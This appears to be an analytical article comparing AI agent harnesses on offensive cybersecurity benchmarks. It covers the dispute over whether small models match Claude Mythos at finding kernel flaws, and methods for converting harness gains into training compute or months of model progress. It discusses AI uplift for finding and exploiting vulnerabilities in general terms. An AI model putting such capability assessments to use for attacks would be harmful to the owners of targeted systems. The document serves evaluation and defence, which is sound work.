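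| Design | Solved in at least one run | Solved in all three runs | Successful runs out of 90 | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Executor** | 19 | 12 | 45 | $0.90 |
| **Executor and evaluator** | 19 | 14 | 50 | $0.64 |
| **Planner, executor and evaluator** | 19 | 16 | 53 | $0.59 |

The extra roles raised the success rate per run from 50% to 59%, but did not increase the number of tasks the agent could solve in three tries. The executor on its own often ran irrelevant checks, sometimes after it had already found the flaw. With a plan, the agent also stopped sooner on tasks it was going to fail, which cut costs. However, the average run took almost three times as long.

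Bouchari and colleagues also tested Claude Code, which solved 19 of the 30 tasks. They call this comparable to their own designs, but Claude Code had only one run per task, while the other scores of 19 count the best of three runs. The fullest design averaged 17.7 tasks per run, so Claude Code did slightly better on a single run. However, it ran on Claude Opus 4.5, so the difference could come from the model.

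With GPT-4.1, an older model, the executor solved 9 tasks. The researchers reported no score for GPT-4.1 with the evaluator or planner, so it is unknown whether the effect of adding those roles depends on the model.

### Five harnesses on one model

*Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues, 2026) compared five harnesses on 33 Cybench tasks, using the model alias2-mini throughout. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which has a commercial interest in the outcome because it developed the model, two of the harnesses (CAI and GCAI) and the system that combines them.

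Claude Code and Codex each solved 15 tasks, but Claude Code read about three times as many tokens as Codex. Mistral's coding agent and GCAI each solved 10, and CAI solved 7. Neither of the company's own harnesses, GCAI and CAI, solved more tasks than any of the general coding agents.

The researchers argue that the best harness is a combination of several. Claude Code, Codex, GCAI and CAI solved 17 different tasks between them when they ran separately, and 19 when they ran in parallel and could share notes in a common file.

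Neither number is strong evidence for combining harnesses. Each harness had only one run per task, so using four harnesses also meant four attempts. In an earlier evaluation, alias2-mini solved 16 of the same tasks with three attempts, only one fewer than the four harnesses together. The shared notes can't explain much of the rise to 19. The paper lists five tasks gained with note-sharing, but CAI solved three of them without reading or writing notes, so chance variation between runs is a simpler explanation for those three.

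The paper's counts also conflict. One appendix table credits CAI alone with 19 tasks and the four harnesses together with 29. The lower counts match the task-by-task list, whose caption calls its results "post-fix anti-cheat", so the higher ones may date from before the researchers tightened their precautions against cheating.

### Where the three studies disagree

| | Dhakal and colleagues | Bouchari and colleagues | Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues |
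|---|---|---|---|
| **Tasks** | 104 web tasks | 30 of the same web tasks | 33 tasks, including cryptography and reverse engineering |
| **Model for the harness comparison** | GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 | alias2-mini |
| **Runs per task** | 2 for the plain agent | 3 | 1 |
| **Limit per task** | $0.75 or $1.50 | 50 steps | Time limit set by task, plus $10 for CAI |
| **Specialised design against a simpler or general one, single attempt** | +5 to +10 points | +9 points | −15 to −24 points |

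In both Dhakal's and Bouchari's studies, the specialised design scores 5 to 10 points higher than the simpler agent when each has one attempt, but this advantage disappears when the simpler agent can try again. Their apparent disagreement about whether specialised designs solve more tasks comes mostly from how they count attempts.

The two studies' accounts of why agents fail are harder to reconcile. Bouchari and colleagues attribute all failures on tasks involving cross-site scripting, a type of web flaw, to the lack of a browser. But in the other study, Codex on GPT-5 solved 72% of such tasks without built-in browser verification, though it had the tools installed on Kali Linux. Bouchari's three tasks of this type may also have been unusually hard.

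In Alias Robotics' results, by contrast, the company's security harnesses scored below Codex and Claude Code on the same model. CAI's $10 limit and small set of tools probably lowered its score, and GCAI is a deliberately minimal program of 1,344 lines. The different tasks or the weaker model may also have contributed. Testing these explanations would require running MAPTA, CAI and Codex on the same model, tasks and budget. On the present evidence, a security harness can perform better or worse than a general coding agent.

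### AISLE's test of smaller models

Bouchari and colleagues found that recognising the flaw was the main obstacle. Their planner named the right type of vulnerability on 23 of the 30 tasks, and the agent solved 19 of those and none of the other seven. Hints in a test about where to look, or what to look for, can therefore remove much of the difficulty.

This problem is central to a dispute about Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major software. Anthropic first released the model only to selected companies and open-source developers, so they could secure important systems before similar models became widely available.

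In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort replied that much smaller models could recover much of the same analysis. Fort is founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. He tested eight models on two flaws that Anthropic had publicised, one in the FreeBSD operating system and one in OpenBSD. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw, including a model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. One of the eight, GPT-OSS-120B, fully explained the subtler OpenBSD flaw.

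Fort concluded that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model". Resilient Cyber's *The AI Cyber Capability Curve* says the research "demolishes" the argument that only frontier models pose this problem.

But Fort and AISLE's other researchers had already narrowed the models' search, much as Incalmo's code had done the technical work for Sonnet 3.5. The FreeBSD kernel has about 7.5 million lines of code, the vulnerable file has 1,653, and the vulnerable function has about 58. The models received the function, so they had to examine about one line in every 130,000. They also received a description of how the function was used and which of its data came from the network. The OpenBSD prompt also included an instruction to consider the comparison central to the flaw, as a penetration tester points out in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*

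Fort acknowledges that the results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an autonomous search. He argues that any good harness narrows the search before a model studies the code closely, as Anthropic's did. Anthropic's harness had Mythos rank files by how likely they were to contain flaws, then start with the most promising. But that ranking only narrowed the search to whole files, and Mythos did it without being told about the flaw.

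### The same flaws with less help

Two other companies repeated the test without narrowing the code as much. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep gave five models either the whole file or only the function and simply asked them to find vulnerabilities. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a test in OpenCode that also started from the file known to contain the vulnerability. The model divided the file into sections, and a separate agent examined each one. Both companies sell security tools, so they too have a commercial interest in how much a harness matters.

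| What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| **Function, with context or a hint (Fort)** | Found by 8 of 8 models | Fully explained by 1 of 8 models |
| **Function, with a plain prompt (Semgrep)** | Three of five models identified it in all 8 runs | No model explained it fully in more than 2 of 8 runs |
| **File, divided by the model (Vidoc Security)** | Opus 4.6: 3 of 3 runs; GPT-5.4: 3 of 3 | Opus 4.6: 3 of 3 runs; GPT-5.4: 0 of 3 |
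| **Whole file, with a plain prompt (Semgrep)** | Main finding in 2 of 8 runs for GPT-5.4 and none for the others | Main finding in 1 of 8 runs for Qwen 3.6 Plus and none for the others |

Semgrep concludes that none of the models it tested found the flaws without "extremely revealing hints". Its results are less clear-cut, because three models recognised the FreeBSD flaw every time they saw the function.

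The Opus 4.6 results are the best evidence for AISLE's argument. The model never reported the OpenBSD flaw when Semgrep gave it the whole file, but it found the flaw in all three of Vidoc Security's runs, which started from the same file. The difference probably comes largely from the harness, although the two companies scored answers differently. Vidoc's method did not help GPT-5.4 on that flaw.

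### False alarms

After Fort published his results, a reader pointed out that one of the models still reported the FreeBSD flaw when shown the corrected code. Fort then gave six models the corrected function three times each, and they raised false alarms in 12 of the 18 runs. GPT-OSS-20B reported a vulnerability in every run on both the flawed and the corrected code, so its answers didn't indicate whether the flaw was present.

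Fort's follow-up, *System Over Model*, tested whether a harness could fix this. For each file in a codebase, its scanner has a model write a short security briefing, look for flaws, and then review each finding several times. On the known FreeBSD file, six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs, and they raised one false alarm in 18 runs on the corrected version. GPT-OSS-20B went from three false alarms in three runs to none, and still found the real flaw in two of three runs.

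Fort then scanned about 35,000 kernel files with GPT-5.4 Nano, a small and cheap model. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review, and he checked the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants. Several were real and previously unreported, and a FreeBSD maintainer publicly confirmed one. The scan is much better evidence than the first test because the model had to search the whole kernel. But stronger tools and a person helped sort the results. Fort also does not claim that the scanner found the OpenBSD flaw.

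An outside test suggests how much that sorting matters. clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* describes running the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two small models. Both missed the known flaw at first, though it usually turned up when clearbluejar repeated the relevant steps. The final lists had 30 and 21 findings, almost all false. Adding a review stage that asked the same model whether an attacker could reach each reported flaw cut the lists to 5 and 4. In a separate test on the known flaw, the new stage kept it in all five runs. clearbluejar designed the stage with this flaw in mind, so it still needs testing on others.

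### Epoch AI's analysis and the curl library

In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into an index in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a flaw. AISLE tested this only by asking models to describe an approach.

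Epoch AI is less certain that Mythos is better than earlier models at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations rose to more than three times their 2025 level in May 2026, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending. Epoch AI cites AISLE's test as evidence that those models were already good at finding flaws, and thinks Mythos's advantage is more that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious.

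The curl library, widely used for transferring data, is a rare case where both companies searched the same project. Mythos found one minor vulnerability. AISLE found six of 18 vulnerabilities disclosed more recently, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026). In a comment on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort says AISLE found its six after the Mythos scan, in code where the Mythos finding had already been fixed.

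This is good evidence that AISLE's full system can find flaws that a Mythos scan missed, but not that the small models could do the same, because AISLE's commercial system uses a range of models. Firefox's results also favor Mythos, with 271 of the 423 security bugs fixed in April 2026 credited to it.

None of these tests used the same harness for Mythos and the smaller models. Running them all in AISLE's scanner, on code with unknown flaws and at equal cost, would show how much the stronger model adds. The comparison would need to count false alarms as well as real flaws, since paying people to check hundreds of findings can make a cheap scan expensive.

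## Converting a harness gain into training compute

A gain in percentage points is hard to interpret outside the benchmark it was measured on. AISI's new harness added 9.8 points on its private tasks and Palisade Research's added 42 on InterCode-CTF, but the tasks and starting harnesses differed, so the second harness isn't necessarily four times as useful. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a common unit, the extra training compute that would have raised the score by the same amount. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

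They applied this unit to "post-training enhancements", a broad term that covers harnesses, prompts and tools as well as further training.

### The compute-equivalent gain

The calculation has three steps:

1. Measure the score *p* of a model trained with compute *C*, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score *p\** of the same model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate *C′*, the training compute that a model of the same family would need to reach *p\** without the enhancement.

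The compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement raised the score by the same amount as training with five times the compute would have. The definition assumes that developers trained every model in the family as efficiently as its compute allowed.

When the enhancement is a new harness, "without the enhancement" means "in the old harness". An evaluator therefore needs scores for models of several sizes in the old harness, but only one score in the new harness. The figures below are invented.

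| Training compute | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| ***C* (the old model)** | 30% | 45% |
| **4*C*** | 42% | Not needed |
| **10*C*** | 50% | Not needed |

The old model's 45% in the new harness beats the 42% that four times the compute achieves in the old one, so the gain exceeds 4. It is also below 10, provided that scores rise steadily with compute. For a single estimate, the evaluator can assume that the score rises in a straight line when compute is on a logarithmic scale. Since 45% lies three-eighths of the way from 42% to 50%,

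*C′*/*C* = 4 × (10/4)^(3/8) ≈ 5.6.

Small errors in the scores change this result a lot. On a test of 100 tasks, a score of 45% has a standard error of about 5 points. A true score of 40% would give a gain of about 3.2, and a true score of 50% would give a gain of 10.

The gain can also depend on the size of the model, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats it as a function of compute, and a single multiplier applies only at a stated level of compute. It also defines the gain in the other direction, as the factor by which an improved method cuts the compute needed for a given score. If a model trained with a third of *C* scored 30% in the new harness, the gain would be 3 by this definition but 5.6 by the first.

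### Why published results usually give a lower bound

Davidson and colleagues used results from other papers rather than running their own experiments. Most of these papers covered only a few model sizes, so the team usually couldn't locate *C′* exactly. Instead, they looked for a smaller model with the enhancement that outperformed a larger one without it, and divided the larger model's training compute by the smaller one's.

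In one such case, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 wrote 100 answers to each maths problem, and a second trained model chose the best. It outperformed the 175-billion-parameter version, which answered without this selection step. The larger version took about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute. The exact figure is unknown because there was no larger version to compare with.

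Most of the enhancements in the survey had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. These figures can be too high, even though they are meant as lower bounds. A larger model trained on too little data for its size scores lower than it should for its compute, which makes it easier for a smaller model to beat. Davidson and colleagues found that asking Google's PaLM models to reason step by step had a gain of about 9 or more on several benchmarks, but the largest PaLM was trained on too little data for its size. Using data from later models, they estimated gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. The later benchmarks involved less mathematics, which probably explains part of the drop.

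Selection may inflate the figures further. Researchers tend to publish results on benchmarks where their method does well, and Davidson and colleagues generally kept the highest valid estimate for each benchmark.

### The estimate for the LATS agent

The survey's main estimate for an agent harness is for Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), which has the model propose several possible actions, try them, reflect on failures and continue from the most promising point. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark, GPT-3.5 in LATS outperformed GPT-4 with a basic prompt. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 took about ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5, which makes the gain from LATS equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute.

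The bound is uncertain because it depends on which GPT-4 score is used for comparison. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (Lifland, Becker and Campos) lists a score of 86.9% for GPT-3.5 in LATS and four published scores for GPT-4 with a basic prompt: 67%, 80%, 82% and 87%. If the highest GPT-4 score is used, GPT-3.5 in LATS only ties it, and the gain is equivalent to about ten times the training compute, not more. The factor of ten is also uncertain because OpenAI has not disclosed the training compute of either model.

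Davidson and colleagues also compared LATS with another harness, ReAct, which is closer to replacing an old harness than to adding one. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, LATS scored 71% and ReAct 32%. GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5 with a plain prompt, so they counted every 15 points as a tenfold increase in compute:

10^(39/15) ≈ 400.

The paper calls this estimate very uncertain, since only two models determine the slope. The gain would have been about 610 if the models had been 14 points apart, and about 270 if they had been 16 points apart. The calculation also assumes that extra training compute would help a model in ReAct as much as it helps one with a plain prompt.

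### Training compute and running costs

Davidson and colleagues estimated that LATS uses about 80 times as much compute on HumanEval as a direct answer. They multiplied eight levels of search by five candidates per level and two model calls per candidate. Lifland and colleagues calculated a figure of about 168 times, which the LATS researchers confirmed.

A compute-equivalent gain leaves out run-time compute because it compares only the compute used in training. A token-efficiency multiplier, such as AISI's 7.7, compares tokens used at run time, and no fixed factor converts one measure into the other. LATS would score well on compute-equivalent gain but could score very badly on token efficiency.

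Training a larger model also raises running costs, but by much less than using LATS does. Under a common rule for efficient training, a model's size grows with the square root of its training compute. A model trained with ten times the compute would be about 3.2 times as large and cost about 3.2 times as much per token. So GPT-3.5 in LATS may match a model trained with ten times the compute, but each answer would cost at least 25 times as much as that model's.

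The running cost may hardly matter for a single attack on a valuable target. LATS needs no training, whereas Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4, far more than most attackers could spend. The running cost matters more to someone scanning thousands of targets.

### Why separate gains can't be multiplied

Suppose one change to a harness has a gain of 4 on a coding benchmark and another has a gain of 6 on a hacking benchmark. Their product, 24, is not the combined gain on either benchmark, because each figure comes from a different curve of score against compute.

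Multiplying the gains from separate changes can also overstate their combined gain on a single benchmark. If one change shows the model its full command history and another has it keep notes, both may fix runs that failed because the model forgot an early finding. The second change then has fewer failures left to fix once the first is in place. Davidson and colleagues expect such diminishing returns, but they found too few studies that tested enhancements both separately and together.

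Their figures for Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on scientific text, show how much the effect of a second enhancement can vary. The second enhancement was majority voting, in which the model answers many times and submits the most common answer.

| Benchmark | Gain from further training | Gain with majority voting added | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GSM8k (school mathematics)** | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |
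| **MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics)** | 5 | 12 | 2.4 |
| **OCWCourses (university courses)** | 67 | 2,400 | 36 |
| **MATH (competition mathematics)** | 1,700 | 1,200,000 | About 700 |

Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausibly high and suspect that the straight-line fit inflated them. But the estimated ratios range from 1.2 to 700, so a ratio from one benchmark can't safely be applied to another, let alone one from mathematics to security.

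### A forecast of combined gains

Lifland and colleagues tried to estimate a combined gain anyway, as part of work at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI models. They wanted to know how much more capable a leaked or openly released model becomes as people develop new enhancements for it. This is the question of how an old model performs in a new harness, extended over several years.

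They collected published gains and adjusted them by judgement to fit an "average task". WebGPT, which lets a model use a web browser, had a gain of about 20 on question answering, for example, and they reduced it to 8 because it helps less elsewhere. They then estimated a total for each of five categories of enhancement, sorted the totals from largest (*G*₀) to smallest (*G*₄), and combined them with the formula

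total gain = *G*₀ × *G*₁^*M* × *G*₂^(*M*²) × *G*₃^(*M*³) × *G*₄^(*M*⁴).

The constant *M* sets how well the gains from different categories combine, from 0, where only the largest gain counts, to 1, where the gains multiply in full. Lifland and colleagues chose 0.6, which they call arbitrary, and found that the total gain had grown about tenfold per year. Values from 0.3 to 0.8, which they also considered defensible, gave growth of 4 to 40 times per year.

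The totals depend even more on *M*. For late 2023, the five categories had gains of 169, 161, 45, 44 (harness designs) and 16. The formula combines these into a total gain of about 1,200 with *M* = 0.3, 45,000 with *M* = 0.6 and 2.4 million with *M* = 0.8.

They had little evidence for choosing between these values. In one check, LATS and ReAct together had a gain of about 1,850 on HotpotQA, slightly more than the 1,600 expected from multiplying their separate gains, which suggested that enhancements can combine well. But Davidson and colleagues derived the same figure of 400 for LATS from its lead over ReAct, not over a plain prompt. If ReAct is the correct baseline for that figure, the check doesn't show how well the two combine.

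Gains from enhancements must also have a ceiling on some tasks. Lifland and colleagues think it would be practically impossible to make GPT-2, a model from 2019, match GPT-4 at competitive programming through enhancements alone. Extrapolating a trend of tenfold growth per year would eventually imply that GPT-2 could do so.

Lifland and colleagues present the forecast as background for experiments rather than as a finished result. Published studies rarely combine enhancements, and they use different underlying models. An experiment could hold the model fixed, add enhancements singly and in combination, and measure the scores directly on benchmarks of dangerous capabilities. It would not need to rely on an average task or convert gains into compute. For this reason, they tentatively recommend that later work concentrate on raw performance.

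### Problems with current models

Evaluators now often don't know how much compute was used to train a model, which the conversion requires. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that training compute was among the subjects on which AI companies disclosed least. AI21 Labs, one of the more open companies, published a figure in 2024 but not in 2025. Outside estimates can fill the gap, but their errors carry over into the result. If a larger model took 5 times the compute of a smaller one rather than 10, the calculated gain halves.

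Post-training causes a second problem, because models of the same family now differ in much more than compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. A curve fitted through these models would wrongly attribute differences with other causes to compute.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined thousands of open models and found that scores varied widely at similar levels of compute. Larger models sometimes scored lower than smaller ones before post-training. The best post-trained models' scores at each level of compute rose much more consistently, which suggests using those scores as the baseline. But the study's six benchmarks didn't include security, and the curve for mathematics shifted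 upwards over time.

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering, show how these difficulties combine. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates that this approach gives a gain of about 10 times, within a range of 1 to 100. Only OpenAI's models had enough data for a reasonably direct estimate. For Claude, Epoch AI had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. About half of Claude's gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from longer thinking at run time, so the estimate for a training method also included the effect of using more compute at run time.

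Reasoning training could also distort an estimate for a harness. If the larger models on the baseline curve had it and the old model didn't, they would reach *p\** with less compute, and the estimate would understate the harness's value.

Newer models make a poor baseline for a similar reason. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about 60-fold each year. The estimate relies partly on subjective weights, but at that rate a baseline family trained with methods three months newer would need about 2.8 times less compute, and the gain in the invented example would fall from 5.6 to about 2.

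### When more compute would not reach the same score

*C′* may not always exist. Davidson and colleagues gave no estimate for many agent harnesses because a model without tools can't browse the web or run code, however much compute went into training it. They suggested comparing two agent harnesses instead.

The conversion works only if a better model could reach the higher score in the old harness. That may not be true of Project Naptime. If the original buffer overflow prompt did limit scores to around 50%, as Glazunov and Brand expected, no amount of training compute would have raised a model's score with that prompt to the 100% that GPT-4 Turbo reached in Naptime. Similarly, on the five networks where every Claude model had failed without Incalmo, *C′* was higher than the training compute of any model tested.

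A very high gain can therefore mean that extra compute does little to raise scores on the test. Suppose that in the invented example there was no model with 10 times the compute, and a model with 100 times the compute scored only 46% in the old harness. Interpolation would then give a gain of about 45 instead of 5.6, even though the new harness still added the same 15 points.

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) studies when a model can learn to do what a harness does. The harness tested collects several independent solutions to a problem and has the model combine them into better ones. With this harness and 85 calls per problem, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 43.6% on competition mathematics. The researchers then trained the same model on transcripts of these runs, but its score without the harness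 levelled off near 36%. A 4-billion-parameter model with the same training closed the gap.

This shows that a model about 2.4 times the size could replace this harness on these problems. It isn't a compute-equivalent gain, because the larger model also learned from the transcripts.

Gai and colleagues also proved that for some tasks, a larger model of the same depth can't replace the harness. One such task is deciding whether a chain of one-way links connects two points in a network. With a harness, the model only has to check whether one point links directly to another, while the harness records which points it has reached and keeps searching. Without one, a model with a fixed number of layers and only brief written reasoning can't solve every case, if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory holds.

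Finding a route through a computer network is a similar problem, and Incalmo's code does part of that work for the model. But the proof concerns networks of unlimited size, so it doesn't set a practical limit for the 25 to 50 machines in the Incalmo tests. It also doesn't cover models that reason at length. In a separate arithmetic experiment, models that learned to write out more steps matched and then overtook a model that used a harness and wrote out fewer steps.

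### No published estimate for security tasks

No study appears to have measured a compute-equivalent gain for a harness on security tasks. The closest work uses other units, such as run-time compute in Wei and colleagues' experiments and calendar time in Epoch AI's index of security benchmarks.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, forecast Cybench scores with both a simple harness and the best public ones. They based the forecasts on release dates rather than training compute because developers no longer published compute figures for most leading models. For January 2026, they predicted 55% with the simple harness and 66% with stronger elicitation. They attributed the small gap to the lack of work on elicitation for Cybench. Reported scores reached 82% by November 2025, which suggests the forecast was too low, although some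 of those scores covered only a subset of the tasks.

Controlled measurements are possible in principle. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* trained a small version of GPT-2 with and without various improvements to its design and training, and measured how much compute each one saved. A similar experiment on harnesses would need models of several sizes trained with the same recipe, all capable enough to act as agents.

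The scores in *Cyber-Zero* nearly allow such an estimate, but for a gain from training rather than from a harness. Training on simulated solutions raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on InterCode-CTF from 41.8% to 64.8%, one task short of the 65.9% that the 32-billion-parameter version scored without that training. If both versions had originally been trained on the same amount of text, the larger one would have taken about four times the compute, and the gain would be equivalent to slightly less than a fourfold increase in training compute. Differences in the two models' original post-training could change that figure.

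Researchers could estimate the harness's gain by also running the two original models in the 2023 InterCode harness. If the larger model scored below 41.8% there, EnIGMA+ would be equivalent to more than a fourfold increase in training compute for the smaller one, under the same assumptions about training.

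## Converting a harness gain into months of model progress

Calendar time is easier to work with than training compute, because developers publish release dates but mostly don't publish compute figures. A harness gain is worth six months if the old model in the new harness does about as well as a model released six months later does in the old harness. Researchers can estimate the months from matched scores, the growth of time horizons, or falling prices. The same gain can come out at under 8 months or at more than two years, depending on the method and trend they choose.

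### Matching scores with later models

Score matching needs only test results and release dates. An evaluator runs the old model in the new harness, finds the first later model that gets the same score in the old harness, and counts the months between the two releases. The comparison between Sonnet 3.5 using Incalmo and Sonnet 4.5 without it was a rough version of this method and gave 11 to 15 months.

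AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses the same matching to compare models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer can't withdraw it. Defenders can therefore use the lag behind closed models to estimate how long they have before today's best abilities become available without safeguards. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short security tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and ten runs on The Last Ones, its simulated company network.

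| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model it matched | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GLM-5.2** | Short tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 |
| **GLM-5.2** | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| **DeepSeek V4-Pro** | Short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| **DeepSeek V4-Pro** | The Last Ones | None (scored below Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 |

AISI summarises the lag as 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek's result on The Last Ones, a cyber range, falls outside the 4 to 7 months, but AISI has only a few cyber ranges and treats them as weaker evidence than the short tasks. The matches on the short tasks stayed the same when AISI ran all 96 with 50 million tokens each, so they don't seem to depend much on the token budget.

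The choice of measure within a test can also matter. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls on AI, reports that Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step network attack, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. An evaluator looking for the closed model that best matches Kimi K3 might pick a different one by average steps than by completed attacks.

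To convert a harness gain into months, an evaluator would replace the open-weight model with the old model in its new harness. The gaps between model releases limit the precision of the result. Suppose the old model scores 20% in the old harness, and models released 5, 12 and 14 months later score 28%, 40% and 52%. A new harness that raises the old model's score to 45% is worth 12 to 14 months of model progress, but one that raises it to 30% is worth 5 to 12 months.

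Real release dates are about as unevenly spaced. Opus 4.6 came out only 2.5 months after Opus 4.5, while Sonnet 4.5 came out seven months after Sonnet 3.7. A model's capabilities can also change after its release date. After its first tests of Claude Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version that completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

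AISI already has data that would suit this method. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, about one every three months, on two cyber ranges at several token budgets. A reader of the full results could look for the later model that got as far on a small budget as each older model did on a large budget. Similar runs with two harnesses instead of two budgets would give a harness gain in months directly.

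### Using the growth of time horizons

A trend in time horizons can fill the gaps between releases. If the horizon of the best models doubles every *D* months, it grows in proportion to 2^(*t*/*D*) over *t* months. The time needed to get from the old horizon to the new one is then

months = *D* × log₂(new horizon / old horizon).

A harness that doubles a model's horizon is therefore worth one doubling time, and a harness that quadruples it is worth two.

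AISI's figures allow a worked example. In February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon on its short security tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In its budget experiments, one recent model's 80% horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, which is a sixfold increase, or 2.6 doublings:

4.7 × log₂(240/40) ≈ 12 months.

In a second example, Lyptus Research measured the horizons of models from GPT-2, released in 2019, to GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 452*, the study used seven benchmarks, including InterCode-CTF, Cybench and CyberGym, and ten security professionals helped calibrate the time estimates for its 291 tasks. The 50% horizon doubled every 9.8 months over the whole period and every 5.7 months among models released since 2024. The two newest closed models had horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trend lines.

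Those horizons assume a budget of 2 million tokens. With 10 million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose to 10.5 hours, or by 1.8 doublings:

5.7 × log₂(10.5/3.1) ≈ 10 months.

Both gains came from larger token budgets, not from redesigned harnesses. They show how the conversion works and how many months of model progress a larger budget can match, but they don't measure what better tools or prompts would add. The two results also aren't comparable, because AISI multiplied the budget by 20 and Lyptus Research by 5, on different tasks and at different success rates.

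The Lyptus figure may also include a gain from retrying. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a short summary of the study, the researchers reran only the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, so its score could rise but not fall. If attempts were independent, a second try at the same budget would raise a 50% success rate to 75%. The real effect is probably smaller. METR found that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, a second try would raise its average from 50% to only 58%.

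### A rough figure for a redesigned harness

AISI's two weeks of harness work come closer to the case of interest. That work cut the tokens needed for a 25% success rate by a factor of 7.7, but AISI did not publish a time horizon for either harness. A rough conversion is still possible if the saving acts like a budget 7.7 times as large, and if the horizon grows with the budget as fast as it did in the 40-minute example. The horizon would then rise by a factor of

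7.7^(log 6 / log 20) ≈ 3.4,

which is worth about 8 months at 4.7 months per doubling. The uncertainty in the saving, which could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 12, widens this to between 6.5 and 10 months. AISI did the harness work in 2025, and the older model it used probably gained less from extra tokens than the model in the example did. Eight months is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

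METR's preliminary result for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max involved an actual change of harness, but on general software tasks. The model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's harness and less than an hour in Codex. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, that gap equals at least 6 months of model progress, though part of it may come from differences in the tasks.

### The doubling time depends on the budget and the harness

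Evaluators measure the doubling time with a particular harness and budget, but these calculations treat it as a fixed rate of model progress. AISI's 4.7-month doubling time comes from a simple harness with 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI later found that the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens, and described the doubling rate as "partly a consequence of the compute budget used in the evaluation". The conversion is therefore partly circular, because changing the budget changes both the horizon and the rate used to convert it into months.

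If the 4.7-month trend were 60% steeper, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months, and the sixfold gain would equal 7.6 months of progress instead of 12. This is only an illustration, because AISI estimated the 4.7 months and the 60% over different periods.

The two answers come from different comparisons. With the small budget, a model would have to come out 12 months later to reach a 4-hour horizon, while with the large budget, a model could have come out 7.6 months earlier and still reached 40 minutes. Score matching means finding a later model in the old harness, so an evaluator who wants the same quantity from time horizons should use a doubling time measured in that harness.

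Because the trends diverge, the gain also depends on the age of the model. If both trends held, the same increase in budget would have raised the horizon of a model released a year earlier by a factor of about 2 instead of 6, equivalent to 5 months of progress instead of 12. An evaluator who measures a harness gain on a recent model therefore can't assume that an older one would move forward by the same number of months.

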